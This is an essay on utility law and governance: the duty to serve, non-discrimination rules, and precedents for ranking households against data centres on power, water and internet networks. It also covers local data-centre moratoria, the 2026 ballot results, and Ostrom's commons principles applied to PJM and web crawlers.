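The duty to serve everyone began with mills and ferries. A village could rarely support two mills, so the owner of the only one could overcharge people or turn them away. English judges therefore required such businesses to serve anyone who asked, as Jermyn and Zimmerman (2025) explain in *Utilities’ Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification*. In return, a lord could make everyone on his manor grind their grain at his mill. American courts later applied this reasoning to railways, which had been giving Standard Oil and other favoured shippers lower rates in exchange for all their business. A company that offers to carry goods, passengers or messages for the public is a common carrier, and must serve everyone on reasonable terms.

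Every American state now has a statute that sets out a utility's duty to serve. In exchange for a monopoly in its territory, the utility must connect new customers there, give them adequate service and keep serving them, at prices the state approves. The duty covers only reasonable requests, but a request can be reasonable even if the utility loses money on it. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a gas company in Queens, New York, extend its pipes to a neighbourhood it didn't want to supply. The Court held that such companies "may not pick and choose" the profitable parts of their territory.

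The duty comes with a ban on discrimination. The Federal Power Act, for example, forbids "undue" preference and any "unreasonable difference" in rates or service. The words "undue" and "unreasonable" allow different treatment if the operator can justify it.

### The same rules protect data centres

A utility can't refuse to supply a chatbot's owner because it thinks a chatbot is less worthy than a bakery. Data centres have already benefited from this rule. FERC ordered PJM in December 2025 to write rules for data centres beside power plants, partly because the lack of rules had led to disparate treatment of these sites, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025). In its June 2026 order, FERC thought PJM's rules might be unduly discriminatory because they had no clear process for large loads in general.

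The December order also protected existing customers. A power plant can't leave the grid to supply a data centre until the two pay for enough new transmission to replace the plant's output. Commissioner David Rosner told E&E News, in *FERC delivers firm guidance on electricity to AI industry*, that generators "cannot abandon existing customers" without doing so.

CoBank's *Duty to serve*, a lender's analysis, argues that data centres are a distinct kind of customer because they can generate their own power and choose where to locate. This is a good reason to narrow utilities' duty to serve them. Judges created the duty for people who had no alternative, and a company comparing sites in ten states has options that a household lacks. Once the company has built, though, it depends on the local utility about as much as its neighbours do.

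The duty to serve might also help people without ranking them above machines. Jermyn and Zimmerman, who work for the Environmental Defense Fund, argue that a utility has to prepare for demand it can foresee, such as heat pumps and electric vehicles. Developers in Southern California building truck-charging depots that each need 2 to 5 megawatts reported that utilities often gave them connection dates as late as 2029. If regulators accepted Jermyn and Zimmerman's argument, a utility that had planned only for data centres could be breaching its duty to everyone else.

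### Which differences justify different treatment

Size is the simplest reason to treat customers differently. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Interconnection and Tariffs for Large Load Customers* (2026) recommends a threshold of 50 megawatts for separate terms, or 100 for a group of facilities, and concludes that these thresholds would capture customers with a significant effect on the grid "in a nondiscriminatory manner". The state's consumer advocate wanted 25 megawatts, while the utilities FirstEnergy and PPL wanted 200 to avoid catching ordinary factories. A size threshold requires no judgement about what the computers are for. Size justifies asking for deposits and long contracts, since one large customer can leave a whole substation idle. It is a weaker reason to cut that customer off first, because 25,000 homes drawing 2 kilowatts each use the same 50 megawatts.

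Regulators most readily accept differences in cost as a reason to treat customers differently, but they want evidence. Basin Electric, a wholesale cooperative in North Dakota, proposed special rates for cryptocurrency miners in 2024, arguing that miners could leave quickly because they invest little in buildings or staff. FERC rejected the rates, finding that Basin had not shown all miners to be riskier than other customers of similar size, Utility Dive reported. Basin could try again with better evidence. By contrast, in 2019 a federal court accepted that a public utility district in Grant County, Washington, had justified every element of a separate rate for a group that included miners, according to *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (Wiseman and McHale, 2026).

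However, cost differences don't justify putting homes first. Homes often cost more to serve per kilowatt-hour than data centres, because they need low-voltage lines and use most of their power during the same few hours. A data centre that has paid for all the capacity it uses also has as good a claim to that capacity as anyone.

Utilities have long been justified in charging less to customers who agree to interruptions, since they don't have to build capacity to serve those customers at the peak. A data centre with backup generators could cope with interruptions too, but if it hasn't agreed to them, a utility that cuts it off is giving it worse service. A regulator that wants to rely on flexibility therefore has to make accepting interruptions a condition of connecting, and apply that condition to every similar customer.

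A real shortage can justify protecting existing customers from new ones. In 2019 two New York gas utilities, Con Edison and National Grid, stopped connecting new customers in parts of their territories because they expected too little pipeline capacity on the coldest days. The state let Con Edison's freeze stand but made National Grid lift its own. Both freezes stopped new homes as well as new businesses, so a rule based on arrival date does not protect a family moving into a new block of flats. It also treats otherwise identical customers differently, which was one of the objections to PJM's plan to cut power to new data centres first.

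Essential need is the most direct reason to put homes first. Regulators already accept this reason for hospitals, and most states limit disconnections in dangerous weather for households that can't pay. But a home may use power to heat a swimming pool as well as to keep insulin cold, and some data centres also meet essential needs, such as storing hospital records or routing emergency calls.

Most of these limits come from statutes, so legislatures can change them. Oregon's 2025 POWER Act directed the state's regulator, the Oregon PUC, to assign data centres the costs of serving them, and the PUC has since created a separate customer class for them at Portland General Electric. The legislature had already decided that data centres differ from other large customers, so the PUC didn't have to prove it from scratch. A state law can't bind FERC, though, and FERC can't regulate retail rates for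 the states. In October 2025 it rejected a data-centre tariff from Tri-State, a Colorado wholesale supplier, because the tariff reached into retail rates (OK Energy Today, *FERC Blocks Tri-State Tariff for Data Center Power Loads*, 2025).

### Rankings that already exist

The most familiar way of ranking electricity users is the utilities' practice of sparing hospital circuits in rotating blackouts, and few people would call it unfair to a nearby shop. Federal law on electricity shortages takes a similar approach. Since 1978 it has required utilities that run short of power for their wholesale customers to give "due consideration to the public health, safety, and welfare", while treating everyone they serve without undue prejudice.

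Natural gas offers the closest precedent for giving homes priority as a class. In the early 1970s, interstate pipelines couldn't deliver all the gas they had contracted to sell. In 1973 the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, ranked gas uses in nine categories, with homes and small businesses first and very large interruptible customers that could burn another fuel last. It put homes ahead of industry under a statute whose ban on undue discrimination is nearly the same as the one for electricity. In 1978 Congress wrote protection for homes, schools and hospitals into law.

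The precedent would only partly help PJM. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the commission's power over pipelines covered cuts in gas they sold directly to factories. But the Federal Power Act leaves retail electricity sales to the states, so FERC has less authority over cuts to electricity customers. The federal ranking for gas also shrank once pipelines stopped selling gas and only carried it for others. FERC now generally requires a pipeline that loses capacity to cut deliveries to all firm customers proportionally, an approach a federal appeals court upheld in 1996. Homes still come first locally, since gas utilities reserve firm space on pipelines and cut industrial customers before households. They do so partly because, if pressure fails in a neighbourhood, workers have to visit every house to relight the appliances safely.

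Common carriers have had to rank uses as well. During the coal and railway strikes of 1922, the Interstate Commerce Commission told railways to move food and essential fuel ahead of other freight, and the Supreme Court upheld its priority system for coal two years later. The European Union has a permanent rule for gas, a 2017 regulation that requires governments to ensure that households, and any essential services they choose to add, can get gas during specified emergencies, such as seven days of extreme cold.

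### Public trust, the right to water and universal service

Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds certain waters, and the land beneath them, on behalf of the public. The best-known modern case is about Mono Lake in California. In 1940 the state's water board let Los Angeles divert streams that fed the lake. The board expected damage but thought it had no choice, because state law ranked domestic use of water above all others. By 1982 the lake had fallen about 45 feet, its salinity had doubled, and coyotes could walk to an island where gulls nested. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that the state must consider the public trust when it allocates water and protect it where feasible, and that it may reconsider old permits. In 1994 the board sharply cut the city's diversions until the lake recovers to a set level, which it has not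 yet reached.

The Mono Lake decision is an awkward precedent for people who want homes to come first, because it took water from a city's households to protect a lake. A 2000 decision by Hawaii's supreme court helps them more. It treated household use, particularly drinking, as one of the purposes of the public trust, required commercial users to justify their share, and sent a disputed allocation back to the state water commission. The public trust doctrine could restrain a data centre that took water from a river under its own permit, but courts have not extended it to power lines.

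The United Nations General Assembly recognised a human right to safe drinking water and sanitation in July 2010, by 122 votes to none, with 41 countries abstaining, including the United States. The resolution isn't binding, but a few courts have used it. In 2011 Botswana's Court of Appeal cited it in allowing San residents of the Central Kalahari to reopen a borehole at their own expense. California recognised the right in 2012, but its law only requires state agencies to consider it when they make policy. In 2014 a federal judge refused to stop Detroit from shutting off water to people who hadn't paid, finding no enforceable right to the service. Uruguay's constitution has gone further since 2004, making the supply of drinking water to the population the first priority among uses, but Montevideo's tap water still turned salty in the 2023 drought.

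Universal service is the policy of getting a basic service to everyone, including people who are unprofitable to serve. It has achieved more than the other two doctrines, mostly by spending money. Wiseman and McHale recall that many farms had no electricity until the federal government stepped in during the 1930s, because utilities lost money on lines to scattered customers. Telecommunications carriers pay into a federal fund that subsidises rural networks, poor households, schools and libraries. The Supreme Court upheld the fund in 2025. These programmes pay for a connection, but they don't give a rural household any priority when the network is congested.

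### Websites and the networks that carry them

A website's owner isn't a common carrier, so the owner can block every crawler, admit only people, or admit only machines without showing that the difference is reasonable. But many American courts require businesses open to the public to make their sites usable by blind customers, so blocking the software that reads pages aloud could be unlawful. Competition law can also restrict a dominant firm. From 2017 a court order stopped LinkedIn from blocking hiQ, a company that collected public profiles, while the two companies litigated whether it could. The case ended in 2022 with a judgment in LinkedIn's favour. The web is therefore the system where putting people first is easiest to justify in law, though it is among the hardest places to enforce it.

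The EU's open-internet regulation of 2015 requires internet providers, unlike the sites whose traffic they carry, to treat all traffic equally, whoever sends it and whatever software they use. A provider may manage categories of traffic differently for technical reasons, but not for commercial ones. For example, it could give video calls in general priority because delay ruins them, but it couldn't slow an AI agent's page requests merely because a program sent them. A provider may also sell services with guaranteed quality, such as a reserved slice of a 5G network, but only if ordinary users' access doesn't suffer. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed moving these rules into a broader Digital Networks Act while keeping the principle of equal treatment.

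The United States has no federal equivalent. The FCC adopted open-internet rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, holding that broadband is legally an information service and therefore not subject to common-carrier rules. California enforces its own open-internet rules, and several other states have some. In the other states, a provider could favour human traffic over machine traffic, or whichever company paid it more.

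### Ranking by use or charging for costs

Wiseman and McHale want large electricity customers to pay the costs they cause, and Pennsylvania's regulator found broad agreement on that principle. The economist Alfred Kahn, who chaired New York's utility regulator in the 1970s, argued that the customers who use a system at its peak should pay for its capacity. On this view, the operator does not have to judge whether computing matters more than baking. Anyone who pays the full cost can have the service, and the money funds more capacity.

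The case for ranking starts from needs that don't depend on income. In 1970 the economist James Tobin argued that societies should distribute some scarce necessities less unequally than the ability to pay for them. In 1996 the water researcher Peter Gleick proposed that everyone should have 50 litres of water a day for drinking, sanitation, washing and cooking, whatever they could pay.

In 1977 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when prices are better than rationing at getting a scarce good to those who need it most. Prices do better when people's needs differ a lot and their incomes don't, and rationing does better when the reverse is true. Drinking water closely fits the case for rationing, because everyone needs about the same amount, while demand for computing fits the case for prices.

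Electricity falls in between. By the earlier estimate, an idle data centre loses about $900 per megawatt-hour. If the price rose to that level in a shortage, a home drawing 2 kilowatts would pay $1.80 an hour. Most households would pay that on a hot evening, while many data centres would shut down or start their generators, so homes would come first without a rule ranking users. But 100 such hours in a summer would cost a home $180, and some poor households would turn off their cooling. A company whose computers earned more than $900 per megawatt-hour would keep them running.

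Most households pay a fixed rate that doesn't change with the hourly price of electricity, so somebody has to decide whose power to cut first in a shortage. Charging users for costs works better in the years before a shortage, when it determines who pays for new plants and lines. Once a shortage starts, it's too late to build a power station.

Putting people first is easiest to defend when it protects only a basic amount of use. Suppose the hypothetical town that used 9 million litres of water on its hottest day had 20,000 residents. Gleick's 50 litres per person would come to 1 million litres, a ninth of the total, and the town could sell the rest at full cost. Putting all household use first, including lawns, would be much harder to justify to a factory or a data centre that had paid its share. Protecting a basic amount is harder with electricity because most utilities cut whole circuits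 in a blackout and can't keep a refrigerator running while shutting off a pool pump.

Texas has combined the two approaches. A 2025 law that includes large electricity users in the state's blackouts also aims to allocate transmission costs properly, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. If data centres paid for all the capacity they used, the state would seldom need to cut them off.

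## Who gets to decide, and what say do the affected people have?

Most bodies that decide how people and machines share these systems let ordinary users comment but give them no vote. Local government is the main exception, and in 2026 residents used it to stop many data centres. A town can refuse land and sometimes water, but it has no control over web crawlers or the regional price of electricity.

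### Who decides and who turns up

| Decision-maker | What it decides | How an ordinary user can take part | Who usually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC and the FCC | Wholesale power and transmission; spectrum | Send written comments | Utilities, technology companies, trade groups |
| State utility commissions | Retail rates, and who pays for new lines | Speak at hearings; in about ten states, elect the commissioners | Utilities, large customers, the state's consumer advocate |
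| Grid operators such as PJM | Auctions, studies, emergency steps | Attend some meetings, without a vote | Member companies, state officials |
| City and county councils | Land use, kerbs, often water | Speak, vote, and in many places force a referendum | Developers early on, residents once they hear of a project |
| The IETF | Technical rules for crawlers | Join a mailing list for free | Engineers whose employers pay for their time |
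| Website owners and Cloudflare | Which visitors get in | Complain or go elsewhere | Paying customers |

Anyone can comment on a FERC case, but a comment that might change a tariff takes a specialist days to write. Congress authorised an office to help the public take part in 1978, but FERC did not open it until 2021. State officials are the main representatives of households. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) quotes Jennifer Danis, of the Institute for Policy Integrity, who expected FERC's June orders to give the states a chance to weigh in.

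Voters have more direct power over some state commissions. In November 2025 Georgians replaced two of their five commissioners after several years of rising bills.

PJM's more than 1,000 members vote in five sectors: owners of power plants, owners of transmission lines, local distributors, other suppliers, and end-use customers. Each sector has a fifth of the vote, and a proposal needs two-thirds to pass. Any two sectors can therefore block a proposal by voting together against it, but end-use customers can't block one alone. Households have no vote of their own, but state consumer advocates vote on their behalf, in the same sector as large factories. State regulators don't vote.

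These rules help explain why none of the members' 12 proposals on large loads won a supermajority, so PJM's board had to choose. On 15 January 2026, a day before the board announced its plan, federal officials and the governors of PJM's states signed a statement of principles. Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026) says the signatories wanted an emergency capacity purchase by September and thought PJM needed no further input from its members. The board agreed to the purchase but wanted members to discuss its design. Governors probably have a better claim than PJM's members to speak for households, which elect them. But the governors and the White House negotiated the statement between themselves, and households could not comment on it beforehand.

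The IETF takes no formal votes. The chairs of a working group judge whether it has reached "rough consensus". Joining is free, but following a group for two years takes almost as much work as a job, and the employers who pay for that are mostly companies with a stake in the result. Cloudflare didn't need consensus to begin blocking AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites in July 2025. A site's owner can change the setting, but most of the site's readers will never know it exists.

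### Pauses and bans

A moratorium stops a government from accepting or approving applications for a set time, usually so that it can write rules. Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) reported over 300 bans and moratoria from 2023 to June 2026, most adopted in 2026. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused data centers, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The two counts may not use the same definitions, so they don't give a reliable growth rate.

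Some of these governments acted before any developer had applied (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). Others are extending existing pauses. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on 9 November to extend its pause through June 2027 (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Permanent bans are rarer. Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first in September (Urbano, *Data Centers*, 2026).

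New York went furthest among the states when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for very large data centres on 14 July 2026, for up to a year. The legislature had already passed a one-year moratorium, but the governor chose to act on her own, according to Hughes's *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (2026). Her order halted about $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Earlier in the year, Maine had come within one House vote of a statewide ban, and legislators had proposed moratoria in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*.

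### How much residents have stopped

In the third quarter of 2026, local opposition stopped 16 American data center projects worth about $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) takes these figures from Relae, which tracks cancellations. Local governments formally refused seven of the projects and ended four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

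Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts cancellations at about $130 billion for the same quarter, twice as much, and at least $260 billion for the first nine months. About half of the projects that met sustained opposition this year were cancelled. Heatmap sells this data to developers. It thinks its total is too low because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment.

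Both totals probably overstate how much construction the country lost. Developers often apply in several places for a single data centre, so they would have dropped some of these projects anyway, and local opposition may only have affected which ones. A project that fails in one county can also reappear in another.

The moratoria themselves seem to have stopped much less. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 moratoria project by project. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centres lie in the affected areas, and SemiAnalysis expects delays to only 2.3 gigawatts, or 11 per cent. Developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. The audit left out a statewide pause by Texas's environmental regulator, which could matter a good deal.

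These findings are compatible because a moratorium mostly applies to future applications, while a refusal ends a particular project. Data centres due to open in 2027 generally got their permits a year or more ago, so refusals in 2026 would mainly reduce what opens in 2028 and later. The audit is good evidence that local resistance won't much affect next year's electricity demand, but weak evidence about later years.

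### The November ballots

On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). That side had also won all six votes earlier in the year. Lundry, who built a tracker for these measures, counted 47 that day in ten states, and also found that the side wanting limits lost only one (*Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). Of the roughly 260,000 votes in his count, 73 per cent favoured restrictions.

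Voters in two Ohio towns overruled their councils. Wilmington's council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80 per cent of voters chose to overturn all four rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed by then. In Ashville, a similar share voted to reject the village's terms with the company EdgeConneX for two data centres and a gas plant.

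Support was much weaker for measures that only changed how decisions are made.

| Type of measure in Lundry's count | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Moratorium | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a set size | 14 | 71% |
| General rules of procedure | 5 | 51% |

Voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed a measure, with 55 per cent in favour, that requires a public vote on any development using more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or about 1.9 million litres of water a day. But in Harwood, North Dakota, about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The Harwood wording didn't mention data centres, which may explain some of the difference.

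### Did the issue sway the midterms?

In CBS's exit poll, 76 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their community, as did 62 per cent of Republicans. It is harder to say whether this changed votes for Congress, because survey results varied with the question asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but only 3 per cent of voters in a survey by TrueDot.ai named data centres as the most important issue.

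TrueDot.ai also split its sample at random. When it asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, 57 per cent answered "a lot" or "some". Of the other half, who were first asked whether the issue had influenced them at all, only 33 per cent reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to want a low number, but the experiment is sound and suggests that the exit-poll figure is too high.

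Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centres were a decisive issue in the midterms. It concedes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too. Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026) describes an analysis by the group Humans First, but Republicans lost ground almost everywhere that year, so the swing in those counties is weak evidence on its own that data centres caused it.

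Lundry's explanation seems the most plausible. He thinks voters were angry about the cost of living, and a data centre was the one part of it they could see and vote against. In the TrueDot.ai survey, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centres. More respondents said that politicians who don't listen had affected their vote (28 per cent) than said data centres had (23 per cent).

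### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland's regulator tightened its connection rules for data centres in 2021, but their share of the country's metered electricity still rose from about 14 per cent that year to 22 per cent in 2024. The rules held back new sites, but companies that already had contracts could go on filling the capacity they had booked. Some developers asked for gas connections instead, so they could generate their own power. The restrictions did give the regulator time, and leverage over later applicants. Since December 2025, new data centres have had to match 80 per cent of their annual demand with additional Irish renewable power, on top of the generation or storage they must provide.

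Local voters had little say over new data centres in South Dublin. In 2022 the county council put a ban on them into its development plan, and the national government ordered the council to remove the ban.

In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people, approved a 166-hectare data centre for Meta. In February 2022 the national government announced a nine-month ban on new data centres larger than 10 hectares that use 70 megawatts or more. In March a party that opposed the Meta data centre came first in Zeewolde's council election, and Meta dropped the plan that summer. The government later made the restriction permanent, except in two areas in the north.

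The national rule achieved its purpose for the largest sites but did little for the wider Dutch queue, which mostly has other causes.

### Decisions made before the public hears of them

Residents can only object to a project they know about, and developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before naming the company or describing the site. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data-centre projects had signed one. In Arizona, Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 in June 2025 to sell and rezone the land for Project Blue while such an agreement kept the customer's name from the public.

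Some secrecy is fair while a company is buying land, because the price goes up if the neighbours learn that a rich company wants their fields. That reason ends once the company has secured the land, and it never applied to the water and power a site will use. Years after Google's data centre in The Dalles opened, the city went to court to keep the company's water use secret.

Tax deals can also limit later decisions. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment cost the state about $930 million in the 2023 financial year. Companies qualify by signing agreements that run to 2035, and the largest can extend them to 2050, so a later legislature would find it hard to withdraw the exemption. Governor Hochul wants New York to repeal its exemption for very large sites, according to her office's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. In Perry, Ohio, 87 per cent of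 voters in November backed a rule that developers seeking certain tax breaks must first provide a financial guarantee.

State governments have often taken decisions about automated vehicles away from cities altogether. Texas has barred its cities from regulating them since 2017, so Austin could not write its own rules after a Waymo car held up an ambulance there. In August 2023 San Francisco's fire department told California's regulator that driverless cars kept getting in the way of its crews. The regulator voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise expand anyway. A bill to give Californian cities more power over driverless cars failed the next year.

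Supporters of state control argue that a self-driving car may cross a dozen cities in an afternoon and can't follow a different rulebook in each. This is a good argument for state rules on braking distances and software, but a poor one for state rules on which kerbs a car may block, because drivers already cope with parking rules that change from street to street.

Voluntary promises that households can't enforce, such as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, give them even less say.

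### What Ostrom found

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom asked why some communities manage a shared resource for centuries while others ruin it. She compared long-lasting arrangements, such as Swiss pastures, Spanish irrigation canals and Japanese village forests, with ones that had failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send to the summer pasture only as many cows as it could feed through the winter, which anyone could check by looking in a neighbour's barn.

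In the arrangements that lasted, the people who had to follow the rules could take part in changing them. Users, or monitors who answered to them, watched how much each user took. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders, and users had a cheap way to settle disputes. It was clear who belonged, and what each user paid or gave up bore some relation to what they got. Outside governments left the group free to organise, and larger systems had several layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

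Ostrom's cases show that these features tend to accompany survival, but don't prove that they cause it. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found her principles well supported, though many of the studies were about small, rural groups.

One of Ostrom's cases is closer to a modern utility. By the 1930s, cities and companies around Pasadena, California, were pumping more from an aquifer, the Raymond Basin, than rain put back. Pasadena sued the other pumpers, and nearly all of them then negotiated a settlement that cut everyone's pumping by the same proportion. A court made the settlement binding, and an official monitor measured each well and published the results every year.

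### Testing PJM, crawlers and Wikipedia

PJM does well on monitoring. Meters record what everyone uses, and an independent monitor publishes what data centres add to the bill. PJM does badly on matching costs to benefits, because households pay much of the cost of other users' growth through the capacity auctions. Households take part in making the rules only through advocates who share one of five sectors. Ostrom's theory implies that people will eventually stop accepting such rules as fair, and the November results seem consistent with that.

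Crawling meets almost none of these conditions. Anyone can send a crawler, so there is no clear membership. Site owners can't identify many of the crawlers they would need to monitor, and a crawler that ignores robots.txt faces no regular penalty. Signed identities would help with monitoring, which might make it possible to penalize the crawlers that sign.

Wikipedia's volunteers write and enforce the editing rules, and the wider Wikimedia community chooses about half of the Foundation's board. But the volunteers don't vote on the paid-access contracts with AI companies. Khattar and Kostakis want to replace such contracts with a "multi-stakeholder settlement", in which large users accept long-term obligations to pay for the commons. Ostrom's first finding, that those who must follow the rules should help make them, supports this. But it would also give AI companies a say, and they are the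 users whose influence Khattar and Kostakis fear. PJM already has this problem, since the companies with the most at stake send the most people.

### Where small-commons findings may not carry over

The roughly 67 million people in PJM's region can't watch one another as herders do. A household sees its bill but doesn't see the data centre that raised it. Herders also expected their grandchildren to use the same meadow, whereas a company can leave when its contract ends. Ostrom and four colleagues raised several such doubts themselves in 1999, when they asked whether lessons from villages would hold for global problems.

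Much of the dispute in PJM is about who should pay for new plants, and Törbel's rule on cows doesn't help much with that question. Monitoring is far easier on a grid, though, because a meter replaces the neighbour who counts cows. The most useful part of Ostrom's work for a system of this size is probably the idea of layered governance, with each decision made by the smallest body that includes most of the people it affects.

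### Central or local decision

The main argument for deciding centrally is that a local vote can reflect only the local drawbacks. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 per cent on data centres nationally, but 65 per cent opposed them in their own town. If every town votes that way, the country gets no data centres, not even those most people would accept somewhere.

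Suppose a data centre is worth $60 million a year to its owner and customers after its own costs. It adds $15 a year to the bills of each of a million homes in the region, or $15 million in total. Its noise and traffic do $400 of harm a year to each of 5,000 homes in the host town, or $2 million in total. The country as a whole gains $43 million a year, but the town's residents are worse off, so it is sensible for them to vote no.

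Now suppose the data centre is worth only $10 million, but pays the town $4 million in taxes. The project causes a net loss of $7 million a year, but the town gains almost $2 million and votes yes. So local control can also lead a town to approve a project that harms the region, which people who see local control as a protection for households tend to overlook.

Refusals also push data centres to other places. Most bans are in metropolitan areas, while two-thirds of new facilities are going elsewhere (Tilton 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). Rural counties often have smaller staffs and less experience bargaining with large companies. A town that turns a data centre away may still pay for it through the capacity auction if it opens in another part of the PJM grid.

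The wait for power lines and power stations is usually longer than the wait for a zoning vote. This weakens another argument made by supporters of central decision-making, that a country competing to build AI can't wait for hundreds of councils.

The case for local decisions is partly that residents know which well runs low in August and which road floods. They also bear the noise, diesel exhaust and blocked pavements, which don't show up in regional averages. A council's mistake affects fewer people than a bad national rule, and other councils can copy whatever works.

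In the first invented case, the owner could pay the town $3 million a year and both would gain. Economists like this solution, but residents seem not to. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's proposed "data center dividend" appears to have backfired. People may reasonably doubt a payment from a company whose name their officials agreed to hide, so ending the secrecy might win more consent than offering more money.

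Cities and counties are best placed to decide on land use, noise, local water and kerbs, within limits set by the state. A regional body needs to decide capacity prices and the order of power cuts, because no town can settle them alone. Households would have a stronger position if their advocates had their own voting sector at PJM, the regional grid operator, though they would still need one ally to block a proposal.
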